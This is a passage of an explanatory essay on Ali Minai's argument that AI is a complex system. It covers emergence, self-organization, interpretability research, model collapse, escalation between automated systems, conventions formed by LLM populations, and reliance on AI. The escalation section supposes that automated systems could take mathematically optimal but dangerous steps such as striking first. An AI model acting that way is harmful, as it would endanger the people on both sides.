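# Ali Minai on AI as a complex systems problem: emergence, self-organization and control

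## Minai's essays and the complex systems ideas behind them

Ali Minai is an engineer at the University of Cincinnati who argues, in essays for the web magazine 3 Quarks Daily, that artificial intelligence is a complex system. A complex system, in his sense, has many parts that interact nonlinearly and produce large-scale order that nobody designs or commands. Ant colonies, cities and brains are standard examples. People more often picture AI as a tool that does what its makers built it to do, or as an agent that pursues goals. If the important behavior of AI instead arises from interactions, someone who knows all the parts may still not know what the whole will do. Minai applies the idea first to a single large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, then to AI inside society, and finally to what anyone can predict or control.

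Minai came to complex systems from neural networks. He studied electrical engineering in Pakistan and moved to the United States in 1985. He started out in AI because brains had always fascinated him, he said in Soapbox Media's *UC professor snags $1M INSPIRE grant from National Science Foundation*, an interview about his grant for research on creativity. He earned a doctorate at the University of Virginia, did postdoctoral work there in neuroscience, and joined the University of Cincinnati in 1993. He has been a full professor since 2011, according to the university's staff profile *Ali A Minai*. He was president of the International Neural Network Society for 2015–16 and chaired the International Conference on Complex Systems in 2011 and 2018. His research covers robot swarms, the spread of ideas through groups, and the hippocampus, a brain region that animals use to find their way. A second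 university profile, *Ali A. Minai*, also lists the relationship between natural and artificial intelligence as a current focus.

His essays on AI include:

- "Fearing Artificial Intelligence" (August 2015), on fear of AI, seven years before ChatGPT.
- "What AI Fails to Understand – For Now" (February 2019), on the limits of machine understanding.
- "To Build a Terminator", with a title that recalls the killing machine of the 1984 film.
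- "Love and Loathing in the Time of ChatGPT" (2023), on the chatbot that OpenAI had released in November 2022.
- "The Ghost in the Machine", Parts I and II (2023), under a phrase that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined in 1949 to mock the idea of a mind housed in a body.
- "The Hazards of AI: Operational Risks" (2023), on risks that come from how people build, use, misuse or perceive AI. Minai separates these from essential risks, which come from the nature of AI itself.

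The complex systems argument stands mainly in the essays of 2023.

### Nonlinearity, self-organization and adaptivity

An interaction is nonlinear when its effect is not proportional to its cause. Road traffic is an everyday case. Take a simple textbook model of one lane, in which average speed falls in a straight line from 100 km/h on an empty road to zero at 120 cars per kilometer. With *k* cars per kilometer, the number of cars that pass a given point each hour is

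flow = 100 × *k* × (1 − *k*/120).

Raising the density from 20 cars per kilometer to 30 increases the flow from about 1,670 cars an hour to 2,250, but raising it from 80 to 90 reduces the flow from about 2,670 to 2,250. The effect of a single driver tapping the brakes also depends on density. On an empty road it delays nobody, but in dense traffic each following driver brakes a little harder than the one ahead, until a car some way back stops.

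Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues produced such a jam in an experiment they published in 2008. They put 22 cars on a circular track 230 meters around and asked the drivers to hold a steady 30 km/h. The track had no bottleneck, and nobody had an accident. The cars moved freely for a while, but small differences in speed grew until several cars stopped. The jam then travelled backward around the ring at roughly 20 km/h while the cars drove forward through it.

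This is self-organization: order that arises from interactions among the parts and not from a plan that someone imposes on them. Each driver reacted to the car ahead, and no driver wanted a jam. (The order need not be useful or pleasant.)

A city's traffic adapts, because commuters who meet the same jam every morning leave earlier or change their route. The ring of cars does not, since its drivers follow much the same rule throughout. Minai calls a complex system that also changes itself in response to its environment a complex adaptive system. The *Introduction and Mission* web page of the Complex Adaptive Systems Lab, which he directs, gives these examples: traffic and communication networks, markets, cities, insect colonies, ecosystems, the immune system, and life itself.

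The lab openly assumes that the same fundamental principles underlie all complex systems, including immune systems and markets, and that research can discover them. Minai's case about AI depends on this assumption, since otherwise there is little reason to think that studying ant colonies would teach us anything about language models. In the 2004 article *Engineering complex systems*, Ottino, an engineer at Northwestern University who was enthusiastic about the subject, conceded that researchers did not agree on where its center lay. Some put it in cellular automata (grids of cells that each follow a simple rule about their neighbors), others in networks. Calling AI a complex system therefore helps identify which questions are worth asking about it, but does not provide a formula for answering them.

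### Three conditions for emergence

Emergence is the appearance, at a larger scale, of a property that no part has and that is not a sum of what the parts do. The weight of a brick wall is no part's property either, but it is only the bricks' weights added up. Minai sets three conditions for an emergent property:

1. It belongs to the whole and to none of the parts.
2. It depends on a specific pattern of interaction among the parts.
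3. Nobody designed that pattern.

He discusses a face in a digital image, an aircraft, an English word and a living organism. These examples meet the conditions less evenly than one might expect.

The aircraft is the clearest example of a system that meets the first two conditions but not the third. No rivet or turbine blade can fly, so flight belongs to the whole, and it depends on how the parts work together, since the same parts in a heap would stay on the ground. But engineers chose the arrangement in order to get flight.

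This conclusion applies to flight, not to aircraft in general. Wings can also flutter, a violent vibration that starts when the airflow and the bending of the wing reinforce each other. Engineers don't want flutter, but like flight, it is a property of the whole. One machine can therefore have both designed and emergent properties. This matters for language models because their makers design the network and the training procedure, but not most of the model's eventual abilities.

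A living organism meets all the criteria. A bacterium, for example, is made of molecules that are not alive, dies if someone blends it, and evolved without a designer.

The English word is nearly as good an example. The letters of "dog" mean nothing separately, and in another order they spell "god". The word's meaning grew out of centuries of use, and no committee settled it. But "interaction" is a slightly generous term here, because letters on a page do nothing to each other. The pixels in a picture of a face don't either. A single pixel has a color but no facial features, and shuffling the pixels destroys the face without changing any of their colors. Any interaction happens in the viewer's eye and brain. The face meets the third condition if the picture is a snapshot taken in a crowd, but not if it is a painted portrait, because the painter plans the pattern.

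The third condition is questionable because it concerns how a thing came about, while the other two concern how it works now. L. L. Zamenhof designed Esperanto in the 1880s. On a strict reading, the meaning of an English word is therefore emergent but the meaning of an Esperanto word is not, even though both carry meaning for their speakers in the same way. Similarly, if a chemist built a bacterium to plan, molecule for molecule, it would eat and divide like a natural one, and it seems odd to say that life is emergent only in the natural one.

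Minai's own research is also hard to reconcile with the strict reading. His University of Cincinnati profile lists a 2018 paper on "self-organized circle formation" by a swarm of robots around an unknown target. The robots communicate only locally, and no central controller assigns them their places, but the engineers plainly wanted a circle. His university page, *Ali A. Minai*, also lists "self-organized control in collective systems" as a research topic, which would be close to a contradiction if self-organization ruled out every kind of intention. It is more sensible to read the condition as requiring only that nobody impose the large-scale pattern directly. An engineer may still write the local rules and hope for a certain result. Under this reading, the swarm's circle counts as self-organized, while the aircraft's flight still does not. The narrower reading probably doesn't help with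 the chemist's bacterium, since the chemist does put every molecule in its place.

### Scale and size

Emergence happens "at a larger scale". Minai uses "scale" to mean the level at which someone describes the system, such as letters or words, molecules or cells, cars or traffic jams. He distinguishes this from size, which is the number of parts.

In 1973 Leon Harmon of Bell Labs published a portrait of Abraham Lincoln made of about 250 gray squares. Up close, a viewer sees only squares, but from across the room the viewer sees Lincoln. The number of parts stays the same while the level of description changes. An image of random noise can have ten million pixels and still show no pattern at any distance.

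This departs from a common reading of the physicist Philip Anderson's "More is Different" (1972), a short article in *Science* that people still quote when discussing emergence. On that reading, new properties appear once a system has enough parts. The title and some of Anderson's examples suggest this. An ammonia molecule, with four atoms, turns itself inside out tens of billions of times a second. A sugar molecule, with around forty, keeps its left- or right-handed form, in this case because it is larger.

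But Anderson's main claim was about levels. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that one could therefore reconstruct the world from them. Chemistry has concepts and laws that particle physics does not provide, and biology has ones that chemistry does not provide. Minai's distinction keeps this part of Anderson's argument but drops the part about the number of components.

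The traffic experiment supports Minai on this point. The jam depended on how closely the cars followed one another, and the same 22 cars would almost certainly flow freely on a track ten times as long. A large number of parts can still be necessary for emergence without being what emergence consists of. Three water molecules cannot freeze, for example, and a pattern of interaction may need a great many parts before it can exist.

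### Contingent and essential emergence

The parts of the face and the word did little to each other without a viewer or reader. Minai calls this kind of emergence contingent, meaning that it exists only relative to an observer or a context. The letters "gift" mean a present to a reader of English and poison to a reader of German, and they are just marks on paper to someone who knows neither language. Essential emergence, by contrast, has physical consequences that need no observer. Bacteria were consuming nutrients and changing the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years before anyone was there to describe them as alive.

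The distinction lets Minai accept in some cases the objection that emergence exists only in the observer's mind, while rejecting it in the case of life.

Minai's distinction differs from the one philosophers usually draw between weak and strong emergence. David Chalmers, for example, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if one could not deduce it even in principle from the lower-level facts, and weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the lower-level laws. Minai asks instead whether the property does anything when nobody is interpreting it. Life could therefore be essentially emergent in his sense and only weakly emergent in Chalmers's.

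The line between contingent and essential is not perfectly sharp. When someone shouts "fire" in a theater and the building empties, the word has a physical effect. This case still fits Minai's definition, because the word has this effect only through people who know English. A harder case is a program that reads the word "delete" in a message and erases a file with no human present. Either the program counts as an observer, or the meaning of a word can have physical effects without one. The first option seems better, but it means that observers need not be conscious, and that an AI system can supply the context in which the meaning of a text exists.

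### Complex systems that people built

Complex systems can be artificial as well as natural, so these ideas can apply to AI. Minai lists power grids, markets, the internet and social networks among the artificial ones. People built the parts of these systems, often to exact specifications, but nobody designed how each system behaves as a whole.

The idea is much older than his essays on language models. Minai, Braha and Bar-Yam (2006), in *Complex engineered systems*, argued that most of the growth in the complexity of human life came in the last two centuries, driven by technology. They noted that George Washington's means of communication did not differ much from Alexander's. Since then, traffic networks, power grids, markets and multinational corporations have emerged, which "defy analytical understanding and seem to have a life of their own". The chapter opens the book *Complex Engineered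 Systems*, whose editors, Braha, Minai and Bar-Yam, also counted supply networks, the World Wide Web and swarms of autonomous aircraft among such systems, and saw designing and controlling them as a central task for engineers.

The North American blackout of August 14, 2003 shows what "a life of their own" can mean. Power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down, and a software fault had disabled the alarms in the utility's control room. The load moved to other lines, which overloaded and shut down too. By evening, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. The protective devices on those lines mostly worked as intended, each protecting its own piece of equipment, but together they spread the failure.

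Minai claims that AI adds real adaptivity to systems like these. The claim makes better sense if it concerns the machines in the system and not the system as a whole, because his own lab counts markets and traffic networks as complex *adaptive* systems without mentioning AI. Markets adapted long before computers because traders learn. In a power grid, an engineer sets the threshold at which a relay trips, and after a blackout the engineer learns and resets it. A machine that learns from data can change its own behavior, so the artificial parts of the system begin to adapt, as only the human parts did before.

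Machines differ in how much they adapt. A trading program that retrains itself every night clearly does. A language model's internal settings usually stay fixed after training. It responds to what the user writes within a conversation, but it generally doesn't change in a lasting way until the developer trains it again, often on data that includes people's reactions to the previous version. Much of its adaptivity therefore belongs to the larger system of model, users and developer.

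## Whether a language model organizes itself, and why it is hard to explain

A language model acquires most of its abilities in training. In Part I of "The Ghost in the Machine", Minai says that training is not, strictly speaking, a kind of self-organization, but he thinks that something still emerges.

A network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another, and they start out random. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The program then computes an error, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next in the text. The error falls from about 1.39 to about 0.69 as *p* rises from 0.25 to 0.5. For each weight, the program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight slightly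 in the direction that lowers it. Training a large model repeats these steps over trillions of tokens.

Minai grants that training is optimization. In the ring of cars, each driver reacted only to the car ahead, whereas in training a procedure outside the network adjusts every weight to reduce a single measure of error. But that measure includes nothing about grammar, meaning or the structure of stories. Take the words "The keys to the cabinet". A network that relies on the nearest noun will predict "is" next, and it will make smaller errors if it somehow keeps track of "keys" and predicts "are". Nobody programmed it to look for subjects and verbs. Minai therefore counts grammar, meaning and story structure as emergent, though only contingently, because a text has them only for someone who knows the language.

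Researchers who study the insides of these networks describe the situation in much the same way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of their field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### The comparison with evolution

Minai compares training with evolution. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more surviving offspring. Eyes and wings are not part of that criterion, yet selection produced both. If an eye can be emergent, optimization during training does not by itself rule out emergence in a language model.

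The comparison answers that one objection well, and it has some support from complexity science. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) group language models with organisms, brains and economies. They call emergence in such systems "knowledge-in" because the systems extract structure from a complex environment. In "knowledge-out" emergence, as in physics and chemistry, complex structure comes from simple parts following simple rules.

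But evolution had no existing eyes to copy, whereas a language model trains on text that already contains the grammar its writers used. Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training in effect programmed it into the system.

A related reply to Minai is that engineers chose the architecture, the data and the objective to get fluent text, so fluency is a property of the whole that somebody designed, like the flight of an aircraft. This reply is about half right. Developers wanted fluent text but did not design the mechanism that produces it, just as a farmer who breeds only from the hens that lay the most eggs gets the eggs she wanted without designing anything inside the hen. The same is true of Minai's robot swarm and its circle.

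The reply is stronger for the later stages of training. Developers now reward models for following instructions, solving mathematics problems and writing code that runs. Any ability they reward on purpose is an explicit objective, however little they know about the mechanism behind it, though the rewards also have side effects that nobody chose. Minai's argument is strongest for a network that has only learned to predict text, and it weakens as developers add other objectives.

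### The stochastic parrot

Minai changed his view of language models during 2023. In "Love and Loathing in the Time of ChatGPT" he called the "stochastic parrot" critique justified. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues coined the phrase in 2021 for a system that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. In Part I of "The Ghost in the Machine" Minai rejected the critique.

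The change is easier to understand if one separates the critique's claims about mechanism from its claims about meaning. A crude version of the claim about mechanism, that a model only replays stored sequences, fails on arithmetic alone. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens, and a training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10^13 of them. Most of the possible sequences are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those in the training set. A model that only replayed stored sequences would soon run out of them, so it must learn regularities that carry over to new sentences. If those regularities include grammar and story structure, as Part I claims, "parrot" is a poor name for a language model.

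None of this settles whether the model's words refer to anything, and Minai changed his mind much less on that question. In *Deep Intelligence*, a journal paper submitted in June 2022, Minai (2023) wrote that such systems have no notion of meaning beyond the statistical regularities in their training data. Part II of "The Ghost in the Machine" still lists meaning grounded in experience among the things that language models lack. He seems to have stopped using the parrot to describe how a model works but kept much of the complaint about meaning.

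### Emergence as a sudden jump

Most AI researchers who write about emergence in language models mean something different from Minai. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In a typical example, which Krakauer and colleagues repeat, a model with 6 billion parameters (roughly, weights) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

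Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the scorer gives credit only when every token is right. If errors are independent, the average score is *p*^10.

| Probability that one token is right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
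|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The model improves by the same small amount from each row to the next. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the all-or-nothing score rises faster and faster.

The same reasoning makes the jump in the addition scores look less sudden. As a rough illustration, treat each sum as three digits that the model gets right or wrong independently. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of single digits correct. Single-digit accuracy rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the two smaller models and by about 13 between the two larger ones, so improvement, if anything, slowed where the scores seemed to leap.

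Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by counting wrong tokens instead of right answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on the strict measure. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities others had labeled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. Their formula assumes that errors are independent, which they concede is false, but the curves still roughly matched its predictions.

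Later studies found jumps that remain when performance is measured differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reexamined two multiple-choice exams using the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, which can rise by any small amount. Performance still rose sharply only after the model's prediction error on ordinary text fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that started from different random numbers. On addition, the models fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reported abrupt changes that coincided across several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. The choice of measure explains many of the published jumps, but probably not all.

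Drawing on the work, Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, that there was no evidence of the whole being greater than the sum of its parts. The experiments don't support so broad a conclusion, because they compare large models with small ones and reveal little about how any one model's abilities relate to its parts. Minai defines emergence by that relation, not by size, and does not require an ability to appear suddenly. An ability that improved smoothly could still belong to the whole network and not to any individual weight. For example, if fairly small models already write grammatical sentences, grammar is not emergent above that size by Wei and colleagues' definition, but it is emergent at every size by Minai's.

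### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues also reject the focus on jumps, but they set a stricter standard for emergence than Minai does. They say a system shows emergence when it reorganizes so that a new description, with far fewer variables, can predict its behavior. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure, density and speed, without tracking individual molecules. The equivalent in a language model would be a small set of internal variables that explain its behavior without reference to individual weights.

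A sudden improvement is not evidence of this. A program missing its final loop does nothing useful until a programmer adds the loop, and then it works completely, but nobody would call the result emergent.

They find the evidence for emergence in language models provocative but incomplete. Minai's argument mostly concerns abilities that nobody explicitly trained for, and they say that calling such abilities emergent rests on unproven assumptions: that the ability is new and general, that simpler models lack it, and that it is surprising given the training data. Grammar is not very surprising, since a model trained on trillions of words of mostly grammatical text has had every chance to learn it.

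Krakauer and colleagues' closest candidate for a simpler description inside the machine itself is OthelloGPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Li's team found that the network had formed an internal representation of the board, which it had never seen. But a later study suggested that this representation was closer to a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence that the network used it to choose moves weak. They conclude that language models show emergent capability at best. They reserve "emergent intelligence" for solving many kinds of problems with a few compact ideas, and regard it as unproven in these models.

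Minai's definition is easier to meet, so meeting it is less informative. Even a tiny network that reads handwritten postcodes contains patterns that nobody designed. The stricter definition is more useful for predicting a model's behavior, because meeting it means a workable simplified theory of the model exists.

### Whether anyone can explain a model's output

Unlike someone studying a brain, the developer of a language model can record every weight and multiplication behind a given word, but Minai thinks such a record explains nothing.

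A complete record of a language model's computation would be long. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a person checking one operation per second would need about 11,000 years for a single token. The main difficulty, though, is that the record would be at the wrong scale. Similarly, a record of every atom in Sugiyama's 22 cars would include the traffic jam, but a reader could study it for a lifetime without learning that each driver in dense traffic brakes a little harder than the one ahead.

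The traffic example also shows where the pessimism may go too far, because the jam has a short explanation. If a language model's abilities are emergent in the sense of Krakauer and colleagues, they should have higher-level explanations too. Raw numbers are useless for explaining these abilities, but that doesn't rule out other explanations.

A 2020 study by Christopher Manning and colleagues at Stanford and Facebook, which Minai cites, supports the same conclusion. It examined BERT, a 2018 Google language model trained to predict hidden words in sentences. BERT contains attention heads, components that set how much the network draws on each word when it processes another. One head correctly connected direct objects to their verbs about 87% of the time, although BERT's training included no explicit grammar instruction. The team also measured the distances between BERT's internal representations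 of the words in a sentence. After a simple mathematical transformation, these distances approximated the number of steps between the words in a grammarian's tree diagram of the sentence.

Manning's team had to fit that transformation using sentences that linguists had already diagrammed. Such a method can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it, and Barez and colleagues urge care on this point. Still, "this head finds the object of the verb" is a partial explanation in terms that people understand, which a list of the network's multiplications would not provide.

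Researchers have since begun to test what a model uses. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a method they call circuit tracing to study how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. According to *WASD* (2026), the method replaces parts of the model with more readable components trained to approximate the original computation. Researchers then trace how these components influence one another on a single prompt and draw the result as a graph.

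One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed components that represent Dallas activating others that represent Texas, and these, together with components for "capital", leading to "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was active as well. To check the two-step route, the team replaced the Texas components with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". So the intermediate step was real, and it made a difference inside the machine before anyone read the answer. (This sits a little awkwardly with Minai's label of contingent emergence, unless the network counts as its own observer.)

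Lindsey's team reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only part of the computation, and a person could need hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words. Krakauer and colleagues quote the team's statement that a faithful description apparently needs "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

The work has become somewhat easier. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way to automate the slow step in which people label a graph's components. *ADAG* (2026) cites a finding by Arora and colleagues that a graph built from a model's ordinary neurons can be about as sparse as one built from specially learned components. If this holds widely, researchers may not always need the learned components, which are a source of error.

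On this evidence, Minai is right about the raw numbers and too pessimistic about explanation in general. But his pessimism is better justified than the Dallas example suggests, because a graph explains one answer to one prompt and doesn't provide a theory of the model. Someone who has traced a thousand answers may still be unable to say what the model will do with the next prompt. Barez and colleagues still see a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and think it could widen as models grow.

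### What animals have that language models lack

In Part II of "The Ghost in the Machine" and in *Deep Intelligence*, Minai contrasts language models with systems that organize themselves without an engineer. His examples are animals, and he thinks their intelligence belongs to the whole body, not just the brain.

An animal starts life with structure that evolution has already tested. The wiring of the spinal cord lets many animals walk or swim almost immediately after birth, and the inherited layout of the visual cortex lets a mammal learn to recognize visual features quickly. Development then adds abilities in stages, so the animal masters simple movements before it has to coordinate complicated ones. A typical language model begins with random weights in a stack of near-identical layers and has to learn everything from data. Minai gives this as a reason it needs so much data.

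Animals also have ready-made coordination patterns. When someone reaches for a cup, dozens of muscles have to act together, and they could combine in an enormous number of ways. Groups of muscles already tend to contract together because of how the body and spinal cord are wired, so the brain only has to select and combine a few of these patterns rather than search through all the possibilities. This is self-organization in the full sense, since no controller works out each muscle's contribution.

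Minai's comparison of training with evolution weakens the contrast. If training resembles evolution, a trained model is like a newborn animal, with its weights as the inherited structure. Trained models behave this way to some extent, since they can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. The claim that they lack ready-made patterns then applies to untrained networks, not to the models people use. Trained models still lack a body that shapes those patterns and an environment that acts back on that body, at least while they learn from stored text alone.

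The remaining issue is grounding. Minai argues that for an animal, meaning comes from experience of a physical world that obeys the same laws as its body, and that a dataset is a limited and distorted selection from that world. A child learns what "heavy" means partly by failing to lift things, while a model trained only on text has only descriptions of heavy things to learn from.

How much this matters depends on how much of the world is already in language. Krakauer and colleagues consider the possibility that language is a more or less complete, compressed representation of the world, and find no definitive evidence for or against it. If it is, text could supply much of what Minai wants from a body. OthelloGPT is weak evidence for this, since it formed something like a board from move lists alone. But a list of Othello moves completely determines the position, while no amount of text determines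 the weight of a particular suitcase. Developers now also train many models on images and sound, which connects some words to something other than words, though a model still can't act on the objects in a recorded image and observe how they respond.

Parts of the 2023 paper quickly became outdated. Minai described most deep learning systems as specialists in a single task, but one chatbot now translates, writes programs and analyzes pictures. He expected deep learning systems to become far better than humans at a wide range of specific, very complex problems, but to fall short of the flexible general intelligence of fairly simple animals. He argued that adding abilities would not close the gap, because there is no complete list of the tasks an intelligent system must perform, and however many an engineer combines, there will always be another. This argument is weaker against a system that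 learns many tasks from one kind of training than against one that engineers assemble task by task. It still applies when a model faces a situation that its training text and pictures did not prepare it for, and animals must handle such unfamiliar situations every day to stay alive.

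## How AI and society change each other: feedback, escalation and dependence

As people use AI, they write differently, practice different skills and guard against new threats, and developers train the next models partly on the results. Minai describes positive feedback loops of this kind, in which an effect strengthens its own cause, in "Love and Loathing in the Time of ChatGPT" and "The Hazards of AI: Operational Risks". These loops involve false text, escalation between automated systems, and growing dependence on machines for thinking.

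### False text

Minai asked ChatGPT for biographies of himself, of a professor he had invented, and of "Grimus Caterwaul". He was concerned that such a model invents plausible facts. Next-token prediction makes this easy, because a professor's biography usually includes a doctorate, a university and a list of awards. A reader can check Minai's biography against his university profile. A biography of an invented professor may read just as well, even though every detail in it is false.

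One false biography does little harm, but Minai worries about institutions publishing such text, search engines returning it, and people and other models reusing it. Newer chatbots often search the web before they answer, which should reduce fabricated answers. It also shortens the feedback loop, because a false page can reach a chatbot's answer soon after somebody posts it, without any retraining.

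A toy model, which is not Minai's, illustrates how much depends on reuse. Suppose a share *f* of existing text is false. Writers of new text, human or machine, make fresh errors at a rate *e* and also repeat some old ones, so the error rate in new text is *e* + *g*·*f*. The number *g* is 0 if nobody relies on existing text and close to 1 if everybody copies and hardly anyone checks. The share stops changing when new text is exactly as false as old text:

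*f* = *e* + *g*·*f*, so *f* = *e*/(1 − *g*) for *g* below 1.

With *e* at 2%, the share settles at 4% if *g* is 0.5, 20% if *g* is 0.9 and 40% if *g* is 0.95. Better models lower *e*, and more checking lowers *g*. Checking is especially effective when reuse is heavy. Cutting *g* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the share, as would halving the rate of fresh errors.

The rise could take a long time, though. If writers draw equally on all text, old and new, and *g* is 0.9, the total amount of text would have to grow about a thousandfold for the share to rise from zero to 10%, halfway to its final level. If writers draw only on the latest batch of text, it would take seven batches. The values of *e* and *g* are made up, and the size of the loop that Minai describes is still conjecture.

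Researchers have closely studied one part of this feedback, the training of models on text that other models wrote. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of models on the output of earlier ones. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarizes the result as the disappearance of rare kinds of content, the tails of the original distribution. This kind of decline is usually called model collapse. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain dialect, and a model writes a thousand documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the dialect is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and in that case the successor never learns of it and cannot pass it on.

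The widely noticed result concerned indiscriminate training on model output. Also in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported that models avoid collapse when synthetic data accumulate alongside human data instead of replacing them. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable for models that train on synthetic data alone, and describes a high share of real data as critical for stability. Researchers are still working out how high that share must be. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) derived guarantees on the minimum rate of fresh human data, because an earlier bound can become uninformative for very high-dimensional data.

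*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a more worrying proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can keep a model from getting better at generalizing. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures, including a model that stops improving and one that gets worse every generation until it is useless. Developers now routinely train on synthetic data, as Marchi and colleagues note, yet language models have become far more capable since 2024. Collapse occurs in experiments, but developers have evidently avoided it so far.

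Maintaining a supply of human-written text may get harder. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), AI output already appears in benchmark tests and even in annotations that researchers paid people to write.

Even a complete cure for model collapse would not end the loop that worries Minai. *Technohybridism* distinguishes the closed loop of training from an open social loop, in which people and institutions select which machine-written text lasts. This social loop can have consequences without any retraining. An editor who checks facts lowers *g*, while a reader who shares whatever sounds right raises it. A model that preserved all the variety in its training data could still repeat a popular falsehood.

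### Escalation

Minai expects defensive and offensive AI to adapt to each other. For example, when a fraudster's model writes a message that gets past a bank's filter, the bank trains the filter on that message, and the fraudster then trains against the improved filter. He also warns that automated systems may take steps that are mathematically optimal yet dangerous. A step is optimal only for the objective the system was given and the opponent it expects. If two sides each calculate that striking first beats waiting, both calculations may be correct and still lead to a terrible result for both sides.

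In a harmless example from 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs that did no learning to set their prices for *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. One program charged 0.9983 times the other seller's price, and the other charged about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each rule was sensible by itself, since one seller wanted to be slightly cheaper and the other could afford to charge more. Together they multiplied the price by about 1.268 every round, which takes a $100 book past $20 million in 52 rounds. The actual price passed $23 million before it came back down. If the two factors had multiplied to less than 1, the price would have fallen.

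Minai's claim about conflict between AI systems is still a conjecture, and findings about pricing programs may not apply to weapons. But experiments do support one premise of the claim, that a population of models can behave in ways that an ordinary test of one model would not reveal.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had copies of a language model play a naming game. The standard version used 24 copies. At each step a program picked two at random, and each chose a "name" from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each copy had a record of only its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a population.

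Matches were rare at first, but by round 15 the populations had typically agreed on a single letter, except those of Llama 2, the oldest of the four models tested. Populations of 200 and populations choosing among all 26 letters also reached agreement.

The choice of letter was more surprising. In a version with only Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is not statistically different from chance. By the third interaction they chose M 56% of the time, because their response to mixed results depended on the letter. A copy that had played M when its partner played Q, then Q when its partner played M, next chose M 85% of the time, but with the letters swapped it chose Q only 45% of the time. Successful matches then reinforced M until it won.

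A tester who gave a single copy every possible history would find this bias. But with two letters, five interactions can go 4^5 = 1,024 ways, and with ten letters they can go 10 billion ways. In practice it may be easier to run the population and watch.

Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn a settled convention by adding copies that always used the other letter. The share required depended on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. It was as low as 2% with Llama 3, or one such copy in a population of 48, and as high as 67% with Llama 2. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter even when no such copies were added.

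The populations' choice of a particular letter is good evidence for emergence in Minai's sense. Their agreement on a letter at all is weaker evidence, because the researchers rewarded pairs for matching. The result is not evidence of escalation, because the game rewards coordination rather than conflict. Each population also consisted of copies of one model, and a preference for M over Q has no moral content.

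The results don't carry over easily from people to machines, either. In similar experiments with human groups, the tipping point was about 25%, which is a poor estimate for both Llama 2 and Llama 3. In a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Petter Holme, who studies networks, says he thinks researchers should stop drawing conclusions about societies of AI agents from human society. He also notes that groups can produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence.

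### Cognitive outsourcing

Minai uses the term "cognitive outsourcing" for people handing mental tasks to machines and growing more dependent on them. People can do more with a machine than before, so they hand over more work, practice less and can do less alone. Meanwhile, work and institutions adjust to what people can do with machines. New situations arise that nobody can handle without them, and these situations deepen the dependence.

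He doesn't see all of this as a loss, and grants that AI also improves decisions. Dependence may not be bad in itself. People depend on writing and clean water, and a surveyor who can no longer work out a square root by hand has probably lost little. It seems more important to ask which abilities people lose and whether anyone can still notice when the machine is wrong.

It is well established that people perform better with AI assistance. Some controlled experiments, but not all, have also found that they perform worse after losing it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some participants access to GPT-5 while they worked on fractions or reading comprehension, then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem without penalty.

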